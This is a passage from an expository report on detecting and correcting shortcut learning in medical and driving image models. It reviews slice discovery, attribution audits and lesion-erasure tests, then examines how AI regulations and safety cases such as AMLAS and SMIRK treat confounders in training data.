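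*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of tests by starting from plausible hypotheses. Language models generate descriptions such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A vision-language model scores how well each object fits the description, and the method keeps the hypothesis if errors become more frequent as the fit improves.

To compare methods, the researchers built a benchmark of over 12,000 images. Three computer-vision specialists defined 42 slices from the errors of five models, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching images to them. On the slices for object detection, 73% of the ten images that GH-ESD ranked highest belonged to the right slice, compared with 63% for HiBug2. The difference in false discoveries was larger:

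| Method | Slices reported | Share that matched a real slice | Share of real slices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiBug2 | 3,666 | 36% | 71% |
| GH-ESD | 102 | 74% | 90% |

A language model judged the matches by a loose standard. The benchmark is also easier than practice, because the researchers replaced every model error outside the defined slices with the correct answer. A real test set contains many such scattered errors, and these produce false discoveries.

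GH-ESD's standard test has a weakness too, because its result can easily be due to chance. It looks for a rising error rate in many small windows of the data, some with as few as five objects, and uses the steepest rise. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation with a significance test, which performed about as well, and the results remained stable after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

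### Choosing slices by risk

Engineers can also choose which slices to test by how dangerous a failure would be. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) proposes a protocol for this, in which a language model suggests risky conditions and engineers review the list. Each condition gets a weight that rises with how severe a missed hazard would be, how often the condition occurs, how hard detection is, and how much people might overtrust the system because of good average results. Simple signals, such as image brightness, identify the frames that meet each condition, and the frames with the highest total weight go into the test.

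In a trial that selected 200 of 1,000 driving frames, the share of selected frames that revealed a "critical failure" rose from 34.0% with random selection to 98.5%. Most of this gain follows from the definition of a critical failure, which counts only frames that meet at least one of the listed conditions. Of the 1,000 frames, 634 met none, so random selection could reach only about 37% on average, even if the detector failed on every eligible frame. Random selection came close to that limit because the detector missed 95.5% of the pedestrians in the random sample.

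The protocol's reporting rule is more useful than this comparison. It requires engineers to state which risky conditions the test barely covered. Only two of the 1,000 frames were taken at night and three had glare, which is too few to provide good evidence, however the frames are selected. A detector that fails on 75% of night frames would still pass both night frames about 6% of the time.

### A weak slice is not yet a shortcut

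A model can do badly on a slice because the images are difficult, the labels are wrong, or the training set had few such examples. Night-time pedestrians are probably a weak slice mainly because they are hard to see. A shortcut leaves a different pattern, which these invented error rates illustrate:

| Test images | Model uses the feature as a sign of illness | Feature only makes images harder |
|---|---|---|
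| Ill, with the feature | 5% | 30% |
| Ill, without it | 40% | 10% |
| Healthy, with it | 40% | 30% |
| Healthy, without it | 5% | 10% |

When a model relies on a shortcut, its errors concentrate where the feature and the label disagree. A search that ignores the label can miss these errors. In the marker example, the rule "marker means ill" is wrong for 10% of the images with a marker and 10% of those without, so neither group looks weak. The failures appear only when the developer separates ill from healthy patients within each group.

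Correctly identifying a subgroup on which a model fails gives reason to suspect a spurious correlation but does not prove one. Yu and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs. It was right for 76.4% of blond people overall but only 33.8% of those in a slice where it performed poorly, and the sample images from that slice were all of men. The network may have learned to associate blond hair with women, but it may also have seen too few blond men to recognise them well.

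Comparing several models can help show whether failures come from difficult conditions or from a model's data. Chen and colleagues found that the worst slices of four object detectors overlapped by 86% on average, which suggests that the conditions were difficult. For three models that identified bears, the overlap was only 31%, which they attributed to differences in the data. One of these models tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when something man-made, such as a zoo fence, was in view. But models trained on data with the same bias can share a shortcut, so overlapping failures don't rule one out. To establish that a model relies on the fence, researchers still have to change the fence and leave the bear unchanged, as they did with hospital markers and surgical ink.

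### Shortcuts that cause no errors

Slice analysis relies on a model's errors, and a shortcut causes errors only on examples where it points to the wrong answer. A shortcut that is more reliable in the collected data therefore leaves less evidence in the test set. If a cue agrees with the label in 90% of 1,000 test images, there are 100 exceptions. At 99% agreement there are ten, and at 100% there are none.

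The COVID-19 datasets in which each source supplied only one class are the extreme case. A network that recognised the source would make no mistakes on the internal test, so an algorithm that groups mistakes would have none to work with. Labelling every image by source wouldn't help either, because the datasets contain no images from the subgroups that could expose the shortcut, such as uninfected patients from the source that supplied the infected ones.

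The Domino benchmark doesn't test this situation. It assumes that the training and test data come from the same distribution, and it uses correlations between 0.2 and 0.8. If each feature is present in half of the images, a correlation of 0.8 means that one image in ten still contradicts the shortcut.

Slice discovery methods favour groups that a person can describe, but a model may rely on a cue that people can't see. Images that share a level of contrast or sharpness may appear to have nothing in common, so a reviewer could dismiss a group produced by a real hospital artefact as incoherent.

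HiBug2 also tries to predict weak slices that weren't found in the available images. It replaces one property of a known weak slice with a similar one, or prompts a language model for combinations that are likely to cause errors. Performance on the predicted slices was 7.6% to 64.6% lower than overall, depending on the task and method. Developers can use these predictions to decide what to collect next, but confirming a prediction still requires images that fit it. Attribution-based audits, which estimate what parts of an image a model relied on, don't require the model to make a mistake.

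## Testing a trained model for cues nobody listed

These audits start with an attribution map, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output, as the saliency maps of the COVID-19 networks did.

### Maps, and clusters of maps

A common method, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards from the output. Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 10 for "horse". The method divides the 10 among the units in the previous layer according to how much each contributed, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels:

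relevance of unit i = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × relevance of unit j

Here zᵢⱼ is the amount that unit i contributes to unit j in the next layer. The pixel scores still add up to 10. If 7 of those 10 points fall on a line of text in the corner and 3 on the animal, most of the score came from the text.

Each map describes only one picture. If one horse photograph in 50 has a copyright tag, someone who looks at 50 random maps has a 36% chance of seeing none from a tagged photograph. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore sorted the maps automatically in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but relied on signals unrelated to the sums. Their method, SpRAy, computes a map for every image, links each map to the ones most like it, and finds clusters of linked maps. Each cluster should correspond to one way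 of reaching an answer. The best-known result, which Delzer and Bender also cite, is that a classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Someone still had to look at the maps and realise that the tag was irrelevant, even though nobody had to list it in advance.

Delzer and Bender found SpRAy much less reliable on their small datasets, which held very few exceptions to the shortcut. It worked almost perfectly when the cue was the brightness of a plain background. But in a set of faces where the cue was how solid a watermark looked, SpRAy picked out 30 unsmiling faces as having the bold watermark, and only six did. For four of the nine datasets, they couldn't get usable labels for every group, and they usually had to draw the clusters by hand. They doubted that someone who didn't already know the cue could have repeated their better results.

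One of the failures is encouraging, though, because SpRAy found a misleading cue that the researchers hadn't planned. In microscope images of tissue from two hospitals, it missed the intended cue, a difference in colour, but grouped images that had a black bar across them, which appeared only on healthy tissue.

### When the user doesn't know what to look for

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanation methods on networks whose shortcuts they had planted. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of training images. In one dataset, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty had the tag. The other datasets were knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

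To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these moved to the cue's class, they counted the network as relying on it. If fewer than 10% moved, they counted it as normal. They then compared each network's attribution maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. These are the results for tagged images, where 1 means identical:

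| Attribution method | Hands, network uses tag | Hands, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the network used it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient map matched the ideal better for the network that ignored the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. With the blurred background, the maps were unreliable even though the researchers knew what to look for.

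An engineer who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at images without one. For three of the four methods, the two kinds of network produced different maps of untagged hand X-rays, with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb. But the engineer has no normal network to compare with, and a map of an untagged image can't highlight a tag.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that work differently. Concept activation measures how sensitive the output is to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms, but not the blur. The user also has to think of the concept first. The second kind ranks training images by their influence on an answer, which helps only if the user picks a test image that contains the cue.

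Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Without explanations, the median rating for a network with a planted shortcut was 4. It was 3 among people who saw any of the three kinds of explanation but hadn't been warned about possible shortcuts. It fell to 2, a rejection, only among people who had been warned and saw explanations from the concept method.

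Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the methods was effective for people without the warning. However, with SmoothGrad or the concept method, these people rated a normal network 4 and the faulty one 3, so the explanations did make them more cautious about the faulty one, though a middling rating wouldn't necessarily stop a release. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown cues and argues that some may be effective.

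### Testing one suspicion across a dataset

Later methods rely less on visual inspection. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduced OSCAR, which tests whether a model uses features linked to a known attribute, such as the patient's sex. It compares three networks: the one being audited, one trained to predict sex, and one trained to predict the disease on data balanced by sex. OSCAR divides every attribution map into regions, ranks the regions by importance, and takes each region's median rank over the test set.

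If the audited network uses sex as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble that of the sex network. But both might simply favour the centre of the image, so OSCAR also calculates how much they agree beyond what the balanced network explains:

partial correlation = (r_AS − r_AB × r_SB) / √[(1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_SB²)]

Suppose the audited network and the sex network correlate at 0.6. If both correlate at 0.7 with the balanced network, their partial correlation controlling for the balanced network is 0.22. If both correlate with it at 0.2, the partial correlation is 0.58, and a shortcut is much more plausible.

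In tests on faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, the scores varied with how strongly the attribute and the label were associated in training. OSCAR can therefore flag a cue that people can't see, but it can't prove that the model relies on that cue, because two networks can use the same region for different reasons. It also needs labels for the attribute and enough exceptions to the association to train the balanced network. The worst COVID-19 datasets didn't have enough exceptions.

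Averaging over a dataset can hide a cue that changes position. If a marker is on the left in half the images and on the right in the other half, neither region may stand out. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) make the comparison for each image and then group images with similar patterns. They found several patterns with different error rates within the same dataset, so an auditor can inspect the riskiest group first. The method can find unexpected locations and patterns, but the auditor still has to identify the attribute behind them.

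Brown and colleagues (2023) proposed shortcut testing in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They train versions of a model that encode an attribute, such as age, more or less strongly, and compare their performance. If the gap between age groups widens as the model encodes age more strongly, age is probably acting as a shortcut. If the gap stays the same, the model may encode age without relying on it. According to Achara and colleagues, the study found that clinical models often encode age or sex, but that this doesn't always lead to unfair predictions. Shortcut testing comes closer than a probe to showing whether a model uses an attribute, but it requires training the model many times.

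### Erasing the disease instead of the cue

To test for cues without listing them, researchers can remove the evidence a model should use. If the model's answer stays the same, it must be relying on something else.

Models that answer written questions about images can rely on cues in the question instead of the image. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on 400 medical questions with and without the images. One model was right 56.5% of the time with the image and 34.5% without it. After further training on medical images and questions, a version of it scored 58.8% with the image and 54.8% without. Accuracy with the image was slightly higher, but the gain from including the image had fallen from 22 percentage points to 4.

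Removing the whole image can't show whether a model relies on the lesion. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, erased only the lesion and filled the hole with plausible tissue. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact, much as DeGrave and colleagues had swapped random patches as well as markers. Their score is the share of lesion-erased images for which the model answers "absent", minus the same share for the control images. A referral to a doctor counts as "absent". A model that always answers "absent" scores zero, as does one that responds only to signs of editing.

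Nine commercial models were right on 83% to 89% of 219 images with lesions. After the lesions were erased, the models still reported them in 41% to 62% of the images, and their scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.47. They never reported a lesion in a blank grey image, so the question alone can't explain the false reports.

Part of a lesion, or its effects on nearby tissue, might have survived the erasure, so two specialists checked 36 erased images and judged the erasure successful in 20. On those 20, the models still predicted the lesion 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). Leftover traces are therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, although 20 images is a small sample. The test doesn't identify what the models used instead.

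The researchers also trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images edited in this way. It reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions and was right on 84.9% of the original images, for a score of 0.76. It had learned to pass the erasure test, but on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy images, each pair showing the same patient with and without a polyp, it did no better than the model it was built from. A later version, also trained on unedited images, did much better on such pairs from a new hospital.

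### Repairing a known shortcut

Delzer and Bender compared five ways to correct a network after it has learned a shortcut. The table averages the results over their nine small, biased datasets. Group accuracy gives equal weight to each combination of label and cue.

| Method | What it needs | Average group accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 65% | 22% |
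| Retrain the last layer on a balanced subset | Cue labels for the subset | 69% | 36% |
| Give more weight to groups with high loss (Group DRO) | Cue labels for all images | 71% | 48% |
| Remove the cue's direction from the internal numbers (P-ClArC) | Cue labels for a sample | 75% | 48% |
| Penalise sensitivity to that direction (RR-ClArC) | Cue labels for a sample | 79% | 61% |
| Add altered images that a teacher has checked (CFKD) | A reliable teacher | 84% | 63% |

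CFKD, the most successful method, changes each image just enough to reverse the network's prediction. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too. If only the watermark has changed, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. CFKD can therefore create images in which the cue and the label disagree even when the original data has none, as in the COVID-19 datasets, where the other four methods can't work.

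CFKD's lead is probably smaller in practice. The teacher in the experiments was a network trained on balanced data, which a developer with this problem lacks. A human expert would have had to judge about 4,000 altered images for a dataset of 1,000. CFKD also failed on one of the tissue datasets, where average group accuracy stayed at 75.4% and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42% to 36%.

The methods that need cue labels did worse when the labels came from SpRAy. On images of ovarian follicles, RR-ClArC reached 79.8% with correct labels but only 68.8% with SpRAy's labels, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%.

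Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, started from much larger collections and made the cue agree with the label in 95% of the training images. Most of their methods divide a network's internal numbers into one set for the disease and one for the cue, and penalise any statistical dependence between the sets. These are the AUCs when the test data reverse the correlation:

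| Method | Fluid around the lungs, with sex as the cue | Deposits in the retina, with an image filter as the cue | Training time for the lung task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.46 | 0.74 | 6 minutes |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 2 minutes |
| Training against a cue detector | 0.64 | 0.93 | 19 minutes |
| Penalising distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 14 minutes |
| The same penalty with rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.98 | 3 minutes |
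| Penalising mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52 minutes |

For the lung task, rebalancing, which shows the network the rare combinations more often, worked about as well as any other method. A simple classifier could still recover the patient's sex from the rebalanced network's disease numbers 67% of the time, compared with 54% after adding the penalty, but the AUC hardly differed. The penalty helped more with the image filter. All these methods need a cue label for every training image.

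### When another cue takes over

Both comparisons measure success by breaking the link between the label and the cue the researchers had chosen. Suppose a marker predicts illness with 90% accuracy, image brightness with 88% and the real sign with 85%. When a developer removes the network's reliance on the marker, the network switches to brightness. Its accuracy is now 88% however the developer shuffles the markers, so the repair looks complete, but at a hospital where brightness is unrelated to illness, its accuracy is 50%.

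Müller and Berens, citing DeGrave and colleagues, acknowledge that a model can move to another cue after developers suppress one. This could easily go unnoticed. Delzer and Bender, for example, had no labels for the black bar on the tissue images, so they couldn't measure whether their corrected networks relied on it.

Erasing the disease from an image is a better check after a repair, because it can expose reliance on any cue outside the erased area. Developers would have to keep such images out of training, or they could repeat MedScope-4B's misleading success. The check also may not work for a disease that is too diffuse to erase, such as pneumonia that has spread through both lungs. Gurram and colleagues left out 623 chest X-ray findings for this reason.

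## What laws and standards ask about training data

Developers can count labels by source, swap markers and erase lesions, but many will do so only if an approval body expects it. The European Union's AI Act has an article on training data, and the FDA has drafted guidance on AI in medical devices. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is preparing rules for aircraft, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published a specification for road vehicles. As of late 2026, none of these data provisions legally binds developers yet.

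### The EU AI Act

Article 10 sets the data requirements for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Developers must examine their data for "possible biases that are likely to affect the health and safety of persons", take measures against them, and identify gaps in the data. A hospital marker that predicts pneumonia fits this description of a bias, although the article doesn't mention confounders or shortcuts.

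The article requires developers to address the origin of their data, which would reveal that one COVID-19 dataset took its infected and uninfected patients from different places. Developers also have to state what they assume the data measure. For the Pittsburgh pneumonia records, an accurate statement would be "deaths among patients who received hospital care". The article stresses biases in systems whose outputs influence later inputs. A tool that changes who gets intensive care is one such system, because it also changes the records that will train its successor.

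The data must be "sufficiently representative" and have "appropriate statistical properties", but a combination of datasets can meet these conditions even if no single dataset does. This is a weakness because a collection of infected patients and a collection of uninfected ones could together have the right ages, sexes and disease rate, and the source would still determine every label. Article 10 also doesn't require developers to record the site and device for each example, report results by subgroup, or test on data from a new source.

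For medical devices, a notified body normally does the check. This is an organisation that an EU government has authorised to assess products before sale. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

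### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA published its draft guidance in January 2025. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) describes it as recommendations on how to develop and maintain AI-enabled devices and what to include in an application to sell them. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, adds that the 67-page document covers a product's whole life.

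The draft doesn't appear to have been finalized. The final version is on the FDA's "B-List" of planned device guidance, the lower-priority of two lists. The draft is easy to confuse with the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is final and covers changes that a manufacturer plans in advance, such as retraining. The current version of that guidance dates from August 2025.

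*AI as health care*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that the FDA increasingly expects developers to validate performance "across representative populations", address bias early and monitor devices after release. Even final FDA guidance isn't binding, but the agency's staff review applications and can ask for missing evidence.

### Learning data for aircraft

EASA's concept paper describes what the agency is likely to expect from companies that apply for approval of a machine-learning system. The second issue, from March 2024, has a long section on data, which tells applicants to eliminate "unwanted bias" but doesn't name confounders or shortcuts. Its list of possible errors includes collecting data "from a single source" and using different cameras in development and in operation. Applicants should identify their sources and be able to trace each dataset back to them.

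The rule on test data is weaker. In safety-related applications, the test set should have "no common data point" with the training and validation sets. A random split of one hospital's images meets that condition, and a model that predicts illness from the marker alone would score 90% on the resulting test set.

EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how far performance in operation can fall below performance in development. Bounds based on a model's complexity are often too loose to be useful for large networks, as the paper acknowledges, so it suggests using a large test set instead. A standard formula of this kind gives the margin around a measured accuracy, for n test images and an accepted chance δ of being wrong:

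margin = √[ln(2/δ) / (2n)]

With 10,000 images and a 5% chance of being wrong, the margin is 1.4 percentage points. This guarantees that the marker rule is at least 88.6% accurate on further images from the training hospital, but its accuracy is 50% at the hospital with random markers. The formula is correct if the images in operation come from the same distribution as the test images, but a shortcut makes that unsafe to assume.

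The paper also suggests that applicants check completeness by dividing the data into cells by operating conditions, such as time of day and weather, and counting the examples in each. Adding the source and the label as dimensions could reveal some shortcuts, because an empty cell would expose a source that supplied only one class. But the paper proposes cells for operating conditions, and the source of a training image isn't one of those.

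EASA has since moved towards binding rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August on a third issue of the concept paper, which covers more kinds of AI and more advanced automation.

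### Road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a voluntary specification for AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. ISO leaves checking compliance to the manufacturer, or to a customer or authority that asks for evidence.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists the specification's main requirements. None of the data requirements mentions confounders or shortcuts, but developers must do a safety analysis of the dataset to find its "insufficiencies", their root causes and the safety requirements they could violate. Testing must also provide confidence in the "absence of unintended functionality", and reliance on a shortcut could count as unintended functionality.

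The specification's idea of independence is stricter than EASA's. According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), it covers the sources of the data and the methods of collecting them, as well as the examples themselves. The paper counts it as a violation if all the data come from the same streets, weather and traffic. By that reading, randomly splitting one collection isn't enough to make the parts independent.

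Developers can turn these broad duties into simple counts. One sample requirement from Abbaspour and colleagues is that the training and validation data contain at least 10,000 images, all annotated. The first COVID-19 dataset that DeGrave and colleagues examined could easily have met this requirement, since it had 112,528 images, all labeled.

Hawkins gives the example of a car that has to recognise British traffic signs. The developers use about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign from German roads and remove the signs that Britain doesn't have. The data should cover every viable combination of six conditions: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Each condition has three or four levels, so there are up to 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 across the 43 types of sign. The dataset is too small to have one image of each.

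The background isn't among the six conditions, so the developers could meet all the data requirements without checking whether wildlife warning signs always appear in front of trees. They also use generative AI to add rain and glare to images. If they edited some types of sign more often than others, the network could learn to identify those signs by traces of the editing.

The example does require independent verification, with data put together by people outside the development team. This guards against developers choosing an easy test, knowingly or not, but it wouldn't help if both teams collected images in the same places.

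### COVID-19 sources and surgical ink

A developer with the first COVID-19 dataset could have found the problem with a table of four numbers:

| Source | Infected | Uninfected |
|---|---|---|
| Journal figures and websites | 408 | 0 |
| NIH | 0 | 112,120 |

The zeros mean that the source determines the label. Article 10, EASA's data objectives and the ISO requirements that Hawkins lists do not call for this table, but some of these rules would probably have exposed the problem.

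ISO/PAS 8800 would have been the most likely to reveal the confounder if someone had applied it to X-rays. A developer who took independence of sources seriously would have tested the network on images from elsewhere, such as the Spanish images, on which its AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70. The FDA's call for representative populations would have had a similar effect, provided that the infected and uninfected test patients came from the same hospitals. Under the AI Act, a developer would have known where both groups came from but might never have compared their origins with the labels. EASA's warning about relying on a single source would have helped little, because the dataset had many sources.

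Ink beside moles is much harder to catch because all four regimes rely heavily on representative data, and in a representative set of skin images, ink appears beside the lesions that worry doctors. Representative data can correct a link that developers created when they assembled a dataset, but it preserves one that comes from medical practice. Likewise, in a representative sample of a hospital's archive, most patients with a collapsed lung would have a chest drain.

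An overall score would barely show the effect. In Winkler's study, the network correctly cleared 84.1% of benign moles without ink and 45.8% of the same moles with ink. If 10% of the benign moles in a test set had ink, the overall specificity would be 0.9 × 84.1% + 0.1 × 45.8% = 80.3%, which would give a developer no particular reason to suspect ink.

The dataset safety analysis in ISO/PAS 8800 offers the best chance of finding such a correlation. In one of the methods that Abbaspour and colleagues describe, a group of analysts goes through the data using guide words such as "No", "Less" and "Wrong". "Less ink beside benign moles" could come up in such a session, but probably only if a dermatologist were present. Abbaspour and colleagues list reliance on expert judgement among the method's limitations. An optional annex to the specification includes saliency maps, but in tests by Adebayo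 and colleagues, such maps highlighted a tag whether or not the network used it.

### What radiology products report

Outsiders can rarely use published evidence to check commercial products for subgroup failures. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* summarises a review that Shannon Walston and colleagues published in June 2026. They collected 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products and looked for results by sex, age and ethnicity. Only 77 studies (14%), covering 52 products (21%), reported both patient demographics and an analysis by subgroup. Such reporting had not become more common over time.

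Many of the subgroups are also small. In the studies of tuberculosis products, 67% of the reported datasets risked having too few patients to compare men and women reliably. For example, if a product detects tuberculosis in 45 of 50 women who have it, its sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 79% to 96%, so a real disadvantage of ten percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

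The review covered published studies, but manufacturers may give approval bodies results they don't publish. It also didn't examine whether results were reported separately for each hospital or scanner, so it can't show how often products have been tested for the confounding in Zech's pneumonia data. A manufacturer could report results for every age, sex and ethnic group even if its product still depended on the hospital's marker.

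### Why the wording is general

The ISO draft of August 2024 states that AI has so many uses in vehicles and changes so quickly that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptable level of risk. EASA's concept paper similarly notes that nobody could list every possible background in images. EASA (2026), a paper for an aviation conference in September, adds that the evidence required should be proportionate to the risk. For instance, a tool may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs.

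These are good reasons not to write a list of forbidden cues into law. A rule about hospital markers would not have covered chest drains or ink. They are weaker reasons not to require procedures, because any developer with labelled data can compare the labels with the data sources and hold back one source for testing, whatever kind of model they use.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes a different criticism of ISO/PAS 8800. The specification assumes that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component. According to the paper, no one has done this for Level 3 systems, which drive the car under some conditions while a person stays ready to take over.

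A system can meet a performance target while relying on a shortcut. In Hawkins's example, the system has to detect stop signs in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres. If 3% of those frames showed stop signs against unusual backgrounds, the system could miss all of them and still meet the target.

The lack of progress found in Walston's review suggests that calls for better reporting aren't enough, although it doesn't prove that a detailed rule would work better. ISO's alternative is for each project to build its own argument that the system is safe, called a safety case, which someone then has to judge. EASA's conference paper suggests that authorities ask how developers selected and labelled their data, and consider what they can review themselves and "what may need independent assessment".

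## Arguing that no unrecorded confounder remains

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about the system, and evidence as something that establishes trustworthy facts, such as test results. The argument is the reasoning that connects them. For example, a developer might claim that a network detects pneumonia reliably at every British hospital and offer test results from three hospitals as evidence. The developer then has to justify inferring from those three hospitals that the network is reliable at all of them, and an unrecorded confounder could make that inference wrong.

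### The data claims in AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. The method is still current, and *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) lists it among recent methods, along with an extension called AMLAS-r.

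Under AMLAS, developers write requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of their data. Relevant data match the setting where the system will work, and complete data cover the range of conditions there. Accurate data have correct labels and measurements, and balanced data have a suitable distribution of classes and important features, such as sex. Developers then claim that these requirements are sufficient and that the training, internal test and final verification data meet them. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that data alone can't guarantee safety.

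None of the four properties rules out a confounder. A set of X-rays could come from the right machines, cover all ages, have correct labels and show equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, while a hospital marker still predicted the illness. In its examples, the guidance warns that a dataset with balanced classes can still be unbalanced in some other feature, and it suggests taking verification data from different hospitals. But it doesn't require developers to check whether the source of an image predicts its label.

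### A published case for emergency braking

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When the radar detects an object on a collision course, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, an autoencoder, rejects objects that don't resemble its training data. The system is meant for a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

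| Property | One of SMIRK's requirements | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Images show the road as the car's camera would | Code reviews and a check of sample images |
| Complete | Pedestrians appear at all distances from 10 to 100 metres | Plots of the data |
| Balanced | The data represent both sexes and different ages fairly | Comparison with Swedish population and accident figures |
| Accurate | Boxes around pedestrians are at most 10% too large | The simulator's own record of where each pedestrian is |

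Engineers who hadn't developed the network tested it on 208,884 verification images, and it met every limit once they added the autoencoder. For example, the system missed pedestrians in 3.2% of images taken within 50 metres of them, below the 7% limit. In 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian, it braked every time and avoided 23 collisions.

### Where a confounder could enter SMIRK

All the images come from one simulator, which has a catalogue of eight human figures and five basic shapes, such as cones and cubes. The catalogue entry is a confounder because it determines both the label and how the simulator draws the object, including whether it has moving limbs. A network could learn some property of the simulator's human figures that real people lack, and the verification images would not reveal this because the figures in them have the same property.

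The training data also contain very few objects other than people. About 98% of the images show a pedestrian, 1.75% show no object and 0.23% show a cylinder, so the rule "any object is a pedestrian" is right for 99.77% of them. Borg and colleagues found that the network needed the cylinders to learn to tell people from shapes, and still learned this imperfectly. The published counts imply that, on the internal test and before the autoencoder's check, the network made false detections in about one in ten images without a pedestrian. The reported rate was only 0.42% because it was averaged over a test set in which 97% of images showed a pedestrian. The autoencoder then rejected every shape, but neither network ever had to process a deer or a road sign.

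Radar could also introduce a confounder. Borg and colleagues gave every pedestrian the same human radar signature and every shape the same simple spherical signature, so the signature matched the label perfectly in the system tests. The pedestrian detector doesn't receive this signal, but the later safety checks do. They acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results.

The balance claim also has a gap, because it compares all eight figures with the Swedish statistics, but the network trained on only three of them, two men and a woman in ordinary or business clothes. The verification data contained a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Adding the autoencoder caused 2,762 more missed detections in these data, of which 2,546 were of the construction worker and 13 of the woman. All the extra misses were within 50 metres. The worker appears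 in roughly 29,000 images at that range, so the system missed him in about 9% of them, above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children but not for him. His clothing may be the reason for the misses, but confirming that would take a paired test with the same figure in different clothes.

How much these gaps matter depends on the system's stated use. Borg and colleagues warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and a cue that exists only in the simulator does no harm while the system stays in that simulator. But they also plan to move it to other simulators and physical demonstrators, where the same cue could fail.

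### What an unsuccessful search is worth

Developers can't conclude that there is no confounder just because they have looked for one and found none. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of reasoning as a fallacy, "arguing from ignorance", and gives the example of claiming that a drone's battery is healthy because it has never had a fault.

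An unsuccessful search is still some evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose the probability that a harmful confounder exists is p, and the search would find it with probability s. If the search never reports a confounder that isn't there, the probability that one remains after it finds nothing is:

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

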